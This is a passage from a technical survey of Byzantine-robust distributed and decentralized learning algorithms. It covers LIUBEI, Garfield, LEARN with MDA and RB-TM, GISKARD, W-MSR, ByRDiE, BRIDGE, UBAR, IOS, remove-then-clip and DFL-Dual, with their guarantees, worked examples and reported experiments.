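In ByzSGD's asynchronous version, each worker has to collect models from most of the servers in every step. LIUBEI avoids this by assuming a synchronous network, where every honest machine replies within a known time. Each worker requests a model from only one server, a different one each step, and runs two checks on the model. If the model fails either check, the worker discards it and asks the next server. With f Byzantine servers, a worker needs at most f + 1 requests per step.

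For both checks, the worker first predicts the next model by applying its own latest gradient to its current model.

The Lipschitz filter checks how sharply the gradient changes. The worker computes a gradient at the model it has received and divides the change in its gradient by the length of its own predicted step. If the gradient changes by 0.3 and the predicted step has length 0.1, the ratio is 3. With four servers, one of them Byzantine, the worker accepts the model only if this ratio is no higher than the 75th percentile of the ratios from earlier steps.

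The second filter limits the distance between the received model and the predicted one. It is needed because a Byzantine server could construct a model that is far from the honest ones but has a gradient that passes the Lipschitz filter. The Lipschitz filter is meant to catch a model that is close to the prediction but moves training in the wrong direction.

LIUBEI needs only 3f + 1 servers and 2f + 1 workers. The servers still exchange models every T steps, and workers then contact all of them. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that training with LIUBEI took about 24% longer than with ordinary TensorFlow, with an accuracy loss of around 5%, and that its throughput was 70% higher than GuanYu's. When one of four servers in their tests was Byzantine, none of that server's models passed both filters. When all servers were honest, workers wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of models.

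These tests used the same four server attacks as the ByzSGD paper, so they don't cover an attacker who designs models to pass the filters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider the worst such attack to be one that uses a model that looks legitimate but makes very little learning progress. They rely on the rotation between servers to keep training moving, since other workers will use honest models in the same step. LIUBEI's assumptions no longer hold if honest replies can arrive late.

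### Garfield: the same ideas as a software library

Popular machine learning frameworks generally assume that all machines are trustworthy. In *Garfield*, Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues (2020) point out that TensorFlow's machines share one computation graph, which a Byzantine machine can use to corrupt the state of honest ones. PyTorch's group communication can block forever if a single process crashes.

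Garfield is a library that works around these problems in both frameworks. Each server builds its own graph and uses the first q gradients or models it receives, so an unresponsive machine can't stall training if q is small enough to leave it out. Garfield includes the rules Krum, the median, MDA and Bulyan. It also has a tool that checks whether the variance of the gradients is low enough for a given rule's guarantee to apply, which would have revealed the problem in the ALIE experiments.

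Guerraoui and colleagues used Garfield to compare the overhead of different levels of protection. Tolerating Byzantine servers as well as workers added 53% overhead compared with tolerating Byzantine workers alone. On GPUs, full Byzantine protection added 22% overhead compared with protection against crashes. It also reduced accuracy by up to 10%, whereas crash protection didn't reduce it.

Communication accounted for more than 75% of the overhead and robust aggregation for 11%. A faster median would therefore save little, while contacting fewer servers, as LIUBEI does, could save much more. The overhead also depended more on the number of machines than on the size of the model. The setups with servers scaled to more machines, but the peer-to-peer setup did not.

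### Servers that are curious but obedient

Some newer multi-server systems address a different threat. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) and *DP2Guard* (2025) both split aggregation between two servers to protect participants' data. They assume that only the participants who send gradients can be malicious, and that the servers follow the protocol and don't collude but may try to infer private information from what they receive.

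ByzSGD makes the opposite trade-off to the two-server designs. It tolerates servers that break the protocol but lets every server see every worker's gradient. The two-server designs can't simply adopt its defence, because if one of two servers sends a false result, no honest majority can outvote it. *DP2Guard* does tolerate Byzantine nodes in the blockchain it runs alongside its servers, provided more than two-thirds of the nodes are honest.

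## Learning as averaging agreement: "Collaborative Learning in the Jungle"

ByzSGD still separates servers from workers, and its proof assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution. El-Mhamdi and colleagues dropped both conditions in *Collaborative Learning as an Agreement Problem* (2020). Every node holds its own data, computes gradients and combines what it receives from all the others. In 2021 they retitled the paper *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*. The jungle is a setting with no server, different data at every node and no limit on message delays.

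The attacker controls f of the n nodes and can delay messages between honest nodes, though not forever. It can't forge or invent identities. As in ByzSGD, a node therefore waits for at most n − f vectors per round, including its own, where n − f is also the number of honest nodes, h.

### Two definitions

In averaging agreement, each honest node j starts with a vector v_j. Let v̄ be the average of these vectors and Δ(v) the largest distance between any two of them. The nodes choose a whole number N, which sets how closely they want to agree. Each honest node then ends with a new vector w_j, such that

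Δ(w) ≤ Δ(v) / 2^N

‖w̄ − v̄‖ ≤ C · Δ(v)

A randomized algorithm must satisfy these bounds with each side replaced by its expected square. C is the averaging constant, and smaller is better. If three honest nodes start at 0, 3 and 6, then Δ(v) is 6 and the average is 3. With N = 3 and C = 0.5, the nodes must end within 0.75 of one another, and their new average must be between 0 and 6.

The result doesn't have to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, so the number of nodes required no longer depends on the size of the model, as it did for Vaidya and Garg.

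For learning, each honest node j has its own cost function Q_j, and the goal is to minimize their average, Q̄. The constant K limits how much the data differ: at any given model, the true gradients of two honest nodes are at most K apart. An algorithm solves C-collaborative learning if, for any chosen δ > 0, the honest nodes end with models x_j such that

Δ(x) ≤ δ

‖∇Q̄(x̄)‖ ≤ (1 + δ) · C · K

These bounds also apply to expected squares. If the data differ between nodes, training may stop at a point where the average cost still has a slope of about C · K. The assumption about K is strong because it has to hold at every possible model. If one node's cost is x² and another's is 2x², their gradients differ by 2|x|, which exceeds any fixed K once x is large enough.

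### Turning one problem into the other

El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that these two problems are equivalent, with essentially the same constant C.

Suppose the nodes have a learning algorithm but want averaging agreement. Each node j uses the loss ½‖x − v_j‖², where v_j is its starting vector. The gradient of this loss is x − v_j, so the gradients of two nodes differ by the distance between their starting vectors, and K equals Δ(v). The gradient of the average loss is x − v̄. If nodes that start at 0, 3 and 6 learn a model of 3.5, the remaining gradient is 0.5, which is also the model's distance from the true average of 3.

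The reverse direction is the useful one for training. The algorithm, called LEARN, uses averaging agreement twice in every step.

1. All honest nodes generate the same random starting model from a shared seed.
2. In step t, each node computes a gradient on a batch of its own data.
3. The nodes run averaging agreement on their gradients, with N equal to log₂ t rounded up. This reduces the gradients' spread to at most 1/t of what it was.
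4. Each node updates its model with the gradient it has obtained.
5. The nodes run averaging agreement on their models with N = 1, which at least halves the spread.
6. After a fixed number of steps, the nodes use the shared seed to choose one step at random and return their models from that step.

Agreement on gradients keeps the update close to the honest average even when the nodes' data produce different gradients. Agreement on models stops the small remaining differences from adding up. If all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution, a simpler version skips step 3 and can make the gradient as small as desired. This version doesn't need ByzSGD's assumption that every pattern of message delivery has some minimum probability.

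The proof is less practical than the algorithm. The number of steps grows as 1/δ³, so halving δ requires eight times as many steps. To calculate this number, nodes need upper limits on K, the gradient noise and how sharply the gradients change. They also need larger batches as training continues. The random choice in step 6 is needed only for the proof, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that returning the last model may be more efficient.

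### Minimum-diameter averaging

LEARN works with any averaging agreement algorithm. One option is minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which ByzSGD's servers use to average the q − f closest of q gradients. In LEARN, the nodes apply MDA, exchange their results, and repeat until the results are close enough.

MDA requires n ≥ 6f + 1. Suppose two honest nodes each receive h vectors and keep h − f. Each selection may contain f false vectors, and the honest vectors in the two selections may differ in 2f places. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the spread by at most

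4f / (h − f)

This is below 1 only if h is greater than 5f. With seven nodes and one attacker it is 4/5.

With six nodes, the attacker can stall the process. Suppose the five honest nodes hold −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1. The attacker sends −1.9 to each node at −1 and delays the message from one of the nodes at 1. Each receiving node then holds −1.9, −1, −1, 0 and 1, and has to drop one value. It drops the 1 because that leaves a range of 1.9, whereas dropping the −1.9 would leave a range of 2. Averaging the remaining four values moves the node only from −1 to −0.975. The attacker does the reverse to the nodes at 1. By sending values closer to −2 and 2, it can make progress as slow as it likes.

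A node also has to compare every possible group of q − f vectors. There are 65,780 such groups with 31 nodes and 5 attackers, and about 6 × 10¹⁶ with 100 nodes and 16 attackers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest a faster version in which each node discards the f vectors farthest from its own and averages the rest. This takes time proportional to the number of vectors, but it requires n ≥ 7f + 1 and only works if a node can trust its own data.

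### Reliable broadcast with trimmed mean

The other algorithm, RB-TM, uses reliable broadcast to prevent equivocation. It needs only n ≥ 3f + 1, and each round works as follows.

1. Every node sends its vector by reliable broadcast.
2. The nodes tell one another whose vectors they have accepted. Each waits until it has also accepted all the vectors on the lists of n − f nodes. Any two honest nodes then have at least one honest node's list in common, and therefore at least n − f vectors.
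3. For each parameter, a node takes the trimmed mean, dropping f values at each end.

The exchange of lists is the "witness" technique that Abraham, Amit and Dolev developed for agreement on single numbers. Because the nodes work from nearly the same vectors, their results converge quickly. With seven nodes and one attacker, each round shrinks the range of every parameter to at most a fifth of what it was. At step 1,000 of LEARN, RB-TM's guarantee requires 11 rounds on gradients and 3 on models, compared with 35 and 4 for MDA.

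However, each of those rounds requires far more messages. Ten nodes send 90 messages if they simply send their vectors to one another, but 1,890 if each uses the reliable broadcast protocol described earlier, even before they exchange lists.

RB-TM's averaging constant is 4f/√h. For a model with one parameter, the proof gives a much smaller constant, 2f/h. The constants differ because the attacker can cause an error in every parameter at once. Suppose each of 26 honest vectors has a 1 in a different position and zeros everywhere else. Any two of them are only √2 (about 1.4) apart. But each of the 26 parameters has a range of 1, so an attacker who could shift every parameter by its full range would move the result by √26 (about 5.1). The trimmed mean limits each shift to a fraction of the range, but the shifts still combine in the same way.

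No algorithm can work with fewer nodes than RB-TM needs in an asynchronous network. If n ≤ 3f, the honest nodes can be split into two groups of at most f, and the attacker can delay all messages between the groups. The attacker then sends the same arbitrary vector from all f Byzantine nodes. An honest node has these f vectors and at most f honest ones, so it can't rule out that its own group is the Byzantine one.

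El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that in a synchronous network MDA needs only n ≥ 4f + 1 and RB-TM n ≥ 2f + 1. The RB-TM bound must depend on signed messages, because agreement without signatures requires that fewer than one third of the nodes be Byzantine.

### How close to the average any algorithm can get

Even with enough nodes, no algorithm can guarantee an averaging constant C below 2f/h in an asynchronous network where each node waits for h vectors.

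Suppose 5 of 31 nodes are Byzantine. Of the 26 honest nodes, 16 hold 0 and 10 hold 1, so the true average is 10/26, or about 0.38. The Byzantine nodes behave like honest nodes that hold 0, and the attacker delays the messages from 5 of the nodes that hold 1. Each honest node that holds 0 then sees 21 zeros and 5 ones. It cannot rule out that all 26 honest nodes hold 0 and the 5 ones come from the Byzantine nodes. In that case the honest vectors would have no spread, and the definition would require it to output 0, so it must output 0 here too. The other honest nodes have to agree with it, so they all end up about 0.38 from the true average.

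The equivalence theorem implies that this limit also applies to learning. A trusted server wouldn't remove the limit, but it could speed up training because nodes would no longer need to agree on models.

For five attackers, the formulas give the following constants when every node waits for h vectors.

| Nodes | Lower bound | MDA | RB-TM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | no guarantee | 6.0 |
| 31 | 0.38 | 13.1 | 3.9 |
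| 34 | 0.34 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.63 |

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe MDA as near-optimal for averaging. This is true when attackers are rare, where its constant approaches 3f/h, one and a half times the lower bound. Close to its minimum of 31 nodes, though, its guarantee is much weaker than RB-TM's.

A node could instead train alone until its own gradient is zero. Every other honest gradient would then be at most K, so the average gradient would be at most K too, which corresponds to C = 1. With five attackers, MDA's guarantee is better than this only with at least 44 nodes, and RB-TM's only with at least 406. For small groups, then, the theory doesn't show that collaboration produces a better model than training alone. Both algorithms may still do far better in practice than in the worst case, and they also give the honest nodes nearly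 identical models.

### Tests without an attacker

El-Mhamdi and colleagues implemented both algorithms with Garfield and PyTorch and ran them on Grid5000, a French research cluster. They trained five image classifiers, from networks with a few thousand parameters to ResNet-50, which has about 23 million. The baseline was an all-to-all system in which every node took the plain average.

With seven nodes, a ResNet-18 model trained on CIFAR-10 followed much the same learning curve as the baseline. With ten nodes, MDA slowed training by a factor of up to 1.7 in the version for identical data and nearly 3 in the version for different data. RB-TM slowed it by a factor of more than 10. The slowdown was greatest for small models, because the baseline left much of the network's capacity unused while the robust versions filled it with extra rounds of communication.

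These tests measured only how much the defence reduces performance. The algorithms were set to tolerate one Byzantine node, but the paper describes no attack, so the results don't show how well they work against one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the evaluation "by no means exhaustive" and their code unoptimized.

### Honest nodes that look like attackers

El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that their algorithms may discard minorities with sharply different views, much as models trained with Krum or the median missed the rarer digits. Suppose 31 clinics train a model and allow for five attackers, but all 31 are honest. Five clinics treat a population that the others rarely see, so their gradients stand apart. When a clinic receives 26 vectors that include those five, MDA drops all five. If their vectors keep arriving, MDA drops them at every step, and the shared model learns nothing from their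 patients.

A better filter can only partly solve this. In the example with 16 zeros and 10 ones, every algorithm that meets the definition has to ignore ten honest nodes, because some of them are silent and the others look like attackers. A group can reduce the harm by setting f lower, but gives up protection against real attackers. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave this trade-off to future research.

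### Fewer messages: random peers

All-to-all exchange limits these algorithms to fairly small groups. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* reduces communication with a method called RPEL, in which each node requests models from a few randomly chosen peers in every round and combines them with a robust rule. Requesting models is safer than letting nodes send them unasked, which would let Byzantine nodes send false models to every honest node in every round.

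An unlucky node might pick mostly attackers, so each node must make enough requests to keep this unlikely throughout training. The required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. If a tenth of the nodes are Byzantine and training takes 1,000 rounds, the paper's general formula requires 594 requests per node for a 99% guarantee in a network of 1,000 nodes, and 801 in a network of a million. The theoretical saving therefore appears only in very large networks, but far fewer requests were enough in the tests. On CIFAR-10, nodes that contacted 6 peers matched the accuracy of nodes that contacted all 19 others.

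RPEL is less general than LEARN because it needs a synchronous network and its guarantee holds only with high probability. As in LEARN, an error remains when honest nodes have different data, and it grows with the share of attackers among the peers a node might draw.

### Giskard: a median by counting

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, June 2026) is also designed for very large networks, but it is designed to keep each participant's model private too. It arranges the participants in a tree of small, randomly chosen committees and finds the median of each parameter by repeated counting.

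1. The committee at the top of the tree announces a test value, starting with 0.
2. Each participant answers 1 if its own value is at or below the test value, and 0 otherwise. It splits the answer into secret shares, one for each member of its committee. A few members can't recover the answer from their shares, but the committee can add up answers without seeing them.
3. The committee checks that every hidden answer is either 0 or 1, replaces any other with 0, and passes the hidden total up the tree.
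4. The top committee adds random noise to protect privacy and reveals the total. If more than half of the participants answered 1, the median is in the lower half of the range, and otherwise it is in the upper half. The middle of that half becomes the next test value.

Ten rounds narrow the range from 2 to about 0.002. A Byzantine participant can change each count by at most 1, however extreme the value it claims to hold. Giskard works only if f < n/4, the network is synchronous, and the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol starts.

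With a million participants, 1% of them Byzantine, Touat and colleagues calculate that the tree makes the busiest participant's load 722 times smaller than if one committee did all the work. The load is still enormous. With 10% Byzantine participants, computing the median of a single parameter requires the busiest participant to send and receive 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. Communication grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so even a linear classifier with 7,850 of them would require about 16 petabytes per training step in the larger network. Most of this communication comes from generating the privacy noise. These figures come from a model based on a working implementation of the cryptographic steps, since nobody has run the system with a million participants.

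Touat and colleagues tested attacks separately and without the cryptography, using 100 participants, 25 of them Byzantine, which is one more than the protocol allows. When the participants' data differed moderately, a model trained on handwritten digits still reached 93% accuracy under inner-product manipulation and 97% under ALIE. They then made the data so uneven that about half of the participants had at least three-quarters of their examples from one class. Accuracy under inner-product manipulation fell to 18%, compared with 47% for the trimmed mean and 97% for a newer filter called CAF. Giskard can't just switch to CAF, because CAF's repeated calculations would be too demanding to carry out on secret shares.

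## Trimmed averaging on a network: from W-MSR to BRIDGE

LEARN and RPEL assume that any node can exchange messages with any other, but on many networks a node can reach only a few neighbours. The oldest defences for such networks use ordinary gossip, except that before averaging, each node discards the most extreme values it has received.

LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) gave the standard version, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*. Each node holds a single number and assumes that up to F of its neighbours may be Byzantine. Each round works as follows.

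1. The node collects its neighbours' values.
2. Among the values above its own, it drops the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It does the same with the F lowest values below its own.
4. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

With F = 1 and equal weights, a node with value 5 that receives 2, 4, 6, 9 and 100 drops the 2 and the 100 and moves to 6. A node with value 0 that receives 3, 4 and 50 drops only the 50, because it received no value below its own.

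As with Dolev and colleagues' rule, any false value that survives trimming lies between two honest ones, so the range of honest values can never widen. Whether it shrinks depends on the network.

### Which networks are connected enough

In one example, two groups of five honest nodes are each fully connected, and a single link joins the groups. Every node in the first group starts at 0, every node in the second starts at 10, and F = 1. The first-group node on the joining link receives only one value above its own, the 10 from the other group, so it drops that value. The node at the other end drops the 0 for the same reason. The two groups therefore stay at 0 and 10 forever, even without an attack.

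More links don't necessarily help. Suppose each group has 50 nodes and each node is also linked to one partner in the other group. An attacker would have to remove 50 nodes to cut this network in two, yet every node still drops its partner's value.

LeBlanc and colleagues captured the problem with a property called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for every two non-empty groups of nodes with no member in common, at least one group contains a node with at least r neighbours outside that group. Both examples are only 1-robust, since no node has more than one neighbour in the other cluster. W-MSR needs more, because a node may drop F values from outside its group, and outside values can influence it only if at least one remains.

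The exact condition depends on whether the attackers can equivocate. Consider a triangle with honest nodes A at 0 and B at 6, a Byzantine node C, and F = 1. C can stall W-MSR, just as it would stall approximate agreement, by sending 0 to A and 6 to B. But if C must send both nodes the same number, the gap between A and B halves in every round, whatever C sends. If C sends −100, A drops both values it receives and stays at 0, while B drops only the −100 and moves to 3. This restriction fits radio, where all neighbours in range receive the same broadcast.

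Against attackers who equivocate, W-MSR works if and only if the honest nodes and the links between them form an (F + 1)-robust network. Nobody knows in advance which nodes are honest, but a (2F + 1)-robust network always meets this condition, because removing the Byzantine nodes takes at most F neighbours from each honest node.

If there are at most F attackers in total and each sends everyone the same value, the exact condition is weaker. It requires that, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, either every node in one group has at least F + 1 neighbours outside that group, or at least F + 1 nodes across the two groups each have that many neighbours outside their own group. The triangle meets this condition for F = 1.

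### From agreement to optimisation

In the mid-2010s Su and Vaidya, and separately Sundaram and Gharesifard, added a gradient step to trimmed averaging. After each average, a node takes a small step down the slope of its own cost function.

They also found that no algorithm can guarantee that the honest nodes minimize the average of their own costs. A Byzantine node can follow the protocol perfectly while using an invented cost function, and its neighbours can't tell it from an honest node with unusual data. Trimmed methods minimize some weighted average of the honest costs, and the attack influences the weights. If three honest nodes have the costs x², (x − 3)² and (x − 9)², the plain average is smallest at x = 4, but a weighted average can be smallest anywhere from 0 to 9.

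*ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) avoids this problem by assuming all honest nodes draw their data from the same distribution. With enough data, the honest nodes' cost functions are then nearly identical, so it hardly matters how an attack shifts the weights.

### ByRDiE: one parameter at a time

The earlier optimisation methods handled only one parameter. ByRDiE splits the training of a larger model into a series of one-parameter problems. All nodes work on parameter k while they hold the others fixed. Each node j drops the F highest and F lowest values it receives and updates its own value by

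x_j(t+1) = (x_j(t) + Σ x_i(t)) / (|N_j| − 2F + 1) − ρ(t) · g_j(t)

The sum runs over the neighbours whose values remain after trimming, |N_j| is the number of neighbours, ρ(t) is a shrinking step size and g_j(t) is the slope of the node's own cost function in parameter k. After T rounds the nodes move on to the next parameter. Unlike W-MSR, this rule always drops 2F values, even if they all lie on one side of the node's own value, so Yang and Bajwa require at least 2F + 1 neighbours.

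Their condition on the network resembles r-robustness. Suppose the Byzantine nodes are removed, along with up to F more incoming links from each honest node. No matter which links are removed, messages from at least F + 1 of the remaining nodes must still be able to reach every other honest node. The two clusters joined by one link fail this condition too, because removing that link in both directions separates them. Yang and Bajwa know of no efficient way to check whether a given network meets the condition, though random networks with enough links usually seem to.

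For convex costs with a strictly convex penalty term, Yang and Bajwa proved that the honest nodes converge to the same model, and that with enough data this is the best model for the shared distribution. The remaining error shrinks as 1/√N_eff, where N_eff is an effective number of examples. If 40 honest nodes hold 30 examples each, N_eff lies between 30, equivalent to a node training alone, and 1,200, equivalent to the nodes pooling their data. N_eff is larger when the honest nodes have more equal influence after trimming.

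The proof also gives only a weak bound on how fast nodes agree, because the bound depends on the number of ways to remove the extra links. With ten honest nodes that each have five honest neighbours, and F = 1, there are 6¹⁰ such ways, or about 60 million.

In the main test, 50 nodes learned to tell handwritten fives from eights, with 10 to 30 examples per node. Ten nodes were Byzantine and sent random numbers between 0 and 1. ByRDiE was more accurate than nodes training alone, while ordinary gossip training failed. Yang and Bajwa also trained a small neural network, which their theorems don't cover, on data from 150 iris flowers. With one Byzantine node in ten, ByRDiE needed 19 passes over the parameters to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 17 for centralized training.

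Sending random numbers is a weak attack, since the numbers don't depend on what the honest nodes are doing. Even so, in a network of 20 nodes, accuracy and agreement both worsened as the number of attackers rose from one to four. With five or more attackers, nodes often had too few neighbours to run the algorithm.

### BRIDGE: the whole model at once

Even with T = 1, a single pass of ByRDiE over a classifier with 7,850 parameters takes 7,850 rounds of messages, and each node computes a new gradient in every round. The nodes can't update the parameters in parallel because each update depends on the ones before it, according to *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019).

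Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, replaced the pass with one step. Each node sends its whole model, combines the models it receives into a vector y_j by a screening rule, and computes one gradient at its own current model:

x_j(t+1) = y_j(t) − ρ(t) · ∇f_j(x_j(t))

BRIDGE comes in four variants, which differ in the screening rule.

| Variant | Screening rule | Minimum number of neighbours | With F = 5 |
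|---|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE-T | Trimmed mean of each parameter | 2F + 1 | 11 |
| BRIDGE-M | Median of each parameter | 1 | 1 |
| BRIDGE-K | Krum, which copies one neighbour's model | F + 3 | 8 |
| BRIDGE-B | Repeated Krum, then trimmed mean | max(4F, 3F + 2) + 1 | 21 |

These are the numbers of neighbours a node needs to run each rule, and they don't guarantee safety. A node with one neighbour can compute the median of its own value and its neighbour's, but that median is just their average, so a Byzantine neighbour could move it anywhere. Fang and colleagues prove convergence only for BRIDGE-T.

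For strongly convex costs, BRIDGE-T matches ByRDiE's rates under the same kind of network condition, again with identically distributed data. Fang and colleagues extend the theory to some non-convex costs, but they assume that the cost function curves upwards in every direction around every point where its gradient is zero. This excludes saddle points, where the cost rises in some directions and falls in others. Neural networks generally have saddle points, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary deep learning. The theorem also restricts where training may start.

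### UBAR: testing a neighbour's model

Trimming uses only a model's parameter values. In *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed that an attack hidden in the natural spread of high-dimensional vectors can defeat it. Their rule, UBAR (first called MOZI), also tests how well a model performs.

A node first keeps as many of its neighbours' models as it expects to have honest neighbours, choosing those closest to its own. It then runs these models on a batch of its own data and averages the ones that do at least as well as its own model. This second test should reject a Byzantine model that is close to the node's own but harmful.

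Fang and colleagues object that two rounds of filtering reduce the number of attackers a node can tolerate. They also call the analysis of MOZI unrealistic because it assumes that Byzantine messages are always outliers. The ALIE attack, for example, violates this assumption because its false values stay within the spread of the honest ones.

The test on local data can also reject honest models. If a node holds only images of threes, it will reject an honest neighbour's model that has learned mostly sevens, because that model will do badly on threes. Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, sorted a set of handwritten digits by label before dividing it among 30 nodes, so that each node had only one or two digits. With five Byzantine nodes, a simple classifier trained with UBAR stayed below 40% accuracy under all three attacks they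 tried.

UBAR does much better when honest nodes have similar data. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 150 nodes data with the same mix of digits and made a fifth of them Byzantine. The honest nodes reached about 93% accuracy under each of three attacks. The two papers used different models and attacks, so dissimilar data may not explain the whole gap.

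### IOS: removing one outlier at a time

*Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization With Robust Aggregation Rules* (Wu, Chen and Ling, 2023) proposed the iterative outlier scissor (IOS), in which each node averages the models it holds, discards the one farthest from the average, and repeats.

Suppose a node that expects two attackers holds 1.0 and receives 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 7 and 9. The average of all six values is 3.35, and the node discards the 9, which is farthest from that average. The new average is 2.22, so it discards the 7, and the remaining values average 1.025. If the node had expected only one attacker, it would have stopped at 2.22. If it had expected three, it would also have discarded the honest 0.8.

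The main weakness of IOS is that it needs an exact count of Byzantine neighbours, which a node in a real network won't have. Zhang and colleagues report that under inner-product manipulation (IPM), honest nodes using IOS reached only 10.9% accuracy on handwritten digits, barely better than guessing, and they blame this requirement. Yang and Ghaderi add that IOS becomes slow when there are many attackers, because the node has to repeat the calculation for each model it removes.

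### Remove, then clip

Yang and Ghaderi's own method needs only an upper limit, δmax, on the Byzantine weight around any honest node. The node discards the models farthest from its own, as long as their total weight does not exceed δmax, and puts its own model in their place. It then clips the others to within a radius τ of its own model, where

τ² = (1/δmax) · Σ w_ij · ‖x_i − x_j‖²

and the sum runs over the models it has kept. Suppose a node at 0 gives each of six neighbours a weight of 0.1, and δmax is 0.2. It receives 1, 1, 1, 4, 10 and 10. It removes both tens, calculates a radius of about 3.1 and clips the 4 to that distance. Its new value is 0.61, whereas plain gossip would have moved it to 2.7.

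The radius adapts to the spread of the models, but it can be very loose. A neighbour whose weight is at least δmax always lies within it, so a node that allows for just one Byzantine neighbour and weighs all neighbours equally never clips anything.

This method doesn't require identical data. If δmax is small compared with γ², the average squared gradient falls to the order of δmax · ζ²/γ². The spectral gap γ is 1 minus the second-largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the honest nodes' mixing matrix, and ζ² measures how much the honest nodes' data differ. The guarantee gets much weaker on poorly connected networks, where γ is small.

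The proof relies on a lemma that bounds the squared error of one aggregation step by 10 · δmax times the largest squared distance to an honest neighbour. A node that ignored all its neighbours would have a squared error no larger than that squared distance, so the lemma is only useful when δmax is below 0.1. The experiments used values of 0.2 and 0.3.

In those experiments, the method performed much better than the lemma suggests. With five Byzantine nodes among 30 and the digits sorted by label, it beat both ClippedGossip, which clips every neighbour's model, and a geometric-median method by 3 to 14 percentage points. With ten Byzantine nodes, its lead over ClippedGossip reached 35 points in one case. Yang and Ghaderi didn't test IOS, and they left out the trimmed mean and Krum because these usually do worse than the geometric median.

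### DFL-Dual: surrounded by attackers

All these rules fail if most of a node's neighbours are Byzantine, because the attackers can then make the honest models look like outliers. DFL-Dual (Sun, Liu and colleagues, *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*) uses the node's own model as a reference instead of trusting the majority.

1. The node creates artificial examples for each participant, itself included, by searching for inputs that would have produced that participant's latest update.
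2. It measures how far apart any two participants are, combining the distance between their models with the distance between their artificial datasets.
3. For each participant, it divides the others into a near and a far group, and selects the group whose models point in the direction most similar to its own. It then scores the participant by its total distance from the selected group.
4. It divides all participants into two groups by these scores and averages the models of the group most similar to its own.

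Sun and colleagues tested ten participants with dissimilar data, six of them Byzantine by default. Under label flipping, DFL-Dual reached 96.6% accuracy on handwritten digits, while a variant of BRIDGE reached 50.3%. IOS reached 0.2%, far below guessing, presumably because the honest nodes had learned the attackers' false labels. When DFL-Dual ran without its artificial examples, a version of ALIE that plants a hidden trigger in the model succeeded 96% of the time on the same digits, compared with less than 1% against the full method.

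In the most extreme test, only two of ten participants were honest, and they had a direct link to each other. The comparison doesn't include honest nodes that train alone, the obvious alternative with so few honest partners. Sun and colleagues also give no convergence proof. The method withstood attackers who know it and try to match all its distance measures, but other attacks could still succeed. It also reconstructs data from updates, which is awkward for a system meant to keep data private. Sun and colleagues say the artificial images reveal almost nothing, but they support this with sample pictures, not a formal guarantee.

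### Finding the attackers for good

Robust averaging usually leaves a permanent error, because honest nodes keep discarding good information and accepting some bad information. Zhang and colleagues try to remove this error by identifying the attackers once, cutting them off and then returning to ordinary averaging. Their method has three phases.

In the first, the nodes train for a while with an existing defence, such as UBAR, IOS or BALANCE, which gives less weight to neighbours with distant models. This brings the honest models close together.

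In the second, each node splits some held-out data into two halves, computes a gradient on each and sends both to its neighbours. The receiving node makes a robust estimate ĝ of the honest average from the first gradients. Its score for neighbour j is, up to a scaling matrix,

S_j = (g_j⁽¹⁾ − ĝ) · (g_j⁽²⁾ − ĝ)

An honest neighbour's two gradients differ from the average only by independent noise, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If a neighbour's data are corrupt, both gradients deviate in the same direction and the score is large and positive.

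A node uses the negative scores to estimate how large an honest score can get by chance. Suppose its neighbours score −3, −1, 1, 2, 40, 50 and 60. Honest scores are roughly symmetric around zero, so the −3 suggests that an honest neighbour could also score 3. The node sets its threshold at 3 and cuts off the neighbours that scored 40, 50 and 60. In general, the node chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of honest nodes among those it cuts off is at most α, which Zhang and colleagues set to 20%.

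In the third phase, the nodes train by plain averaging on the remaining links. A node may drop a neighbour that still receives its updates, so each node rescales its gradient to correct for unequal influence. If the second phase has removed every attacker and left the honest nodes connected, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√(hK), where h is the number of honest nodes and K is the number of steps. This is the usual rate without attackers, and no permanent error remains.

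With 150 nodes, a fifth of them Byzantine, the method found all the attackers in every test on handwritten digits. Under IPM it raised the accuracy of IOS from 10.9% to 97.4%, but that of BALANCE only from 97.2% to 97.3%. Up to 39.9% of the nodes cut off were honest, about twice the target, but the network had enough links to tolerate the loss. In simulations, detection became less reliable when 30% or more of the nodes were attackers. The length of the first phase also depended on the attack, with 30 steps under IPM and 100 under the others, and nodes in a real network wouldn't know which attack to prepare for.

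The guarantee assumes that honest nodes have identically distributed data and that attackers differ from them clearly enough to detect. It also models a Byzantine node as one whose data come from a different distribution, which is much narrower than allowing it to send anything. A node that can send anything could get a negative score by sending two gradients that deviate in opposite directions. It could also behave honestly until the second phase ends and then attack, when its neighbours have returned to plain averaging and a single Byzantine node can move their average to any value.

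## ClippedGossip and the network of two clusters

In ClippedGossip, which He and colleagues proposed in 2022, each node uses every neighbour's model in every round but limits how far any one neighbour can move the node's model. The method is meant for sparse networks whose honest nodes hold different data, where trimming tends to discard honest models.

### One clipped round

In each round, node i computes

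x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W(i,j) · (x_i(t) + Clip(x_j(t) − x_i(t), τ_i))

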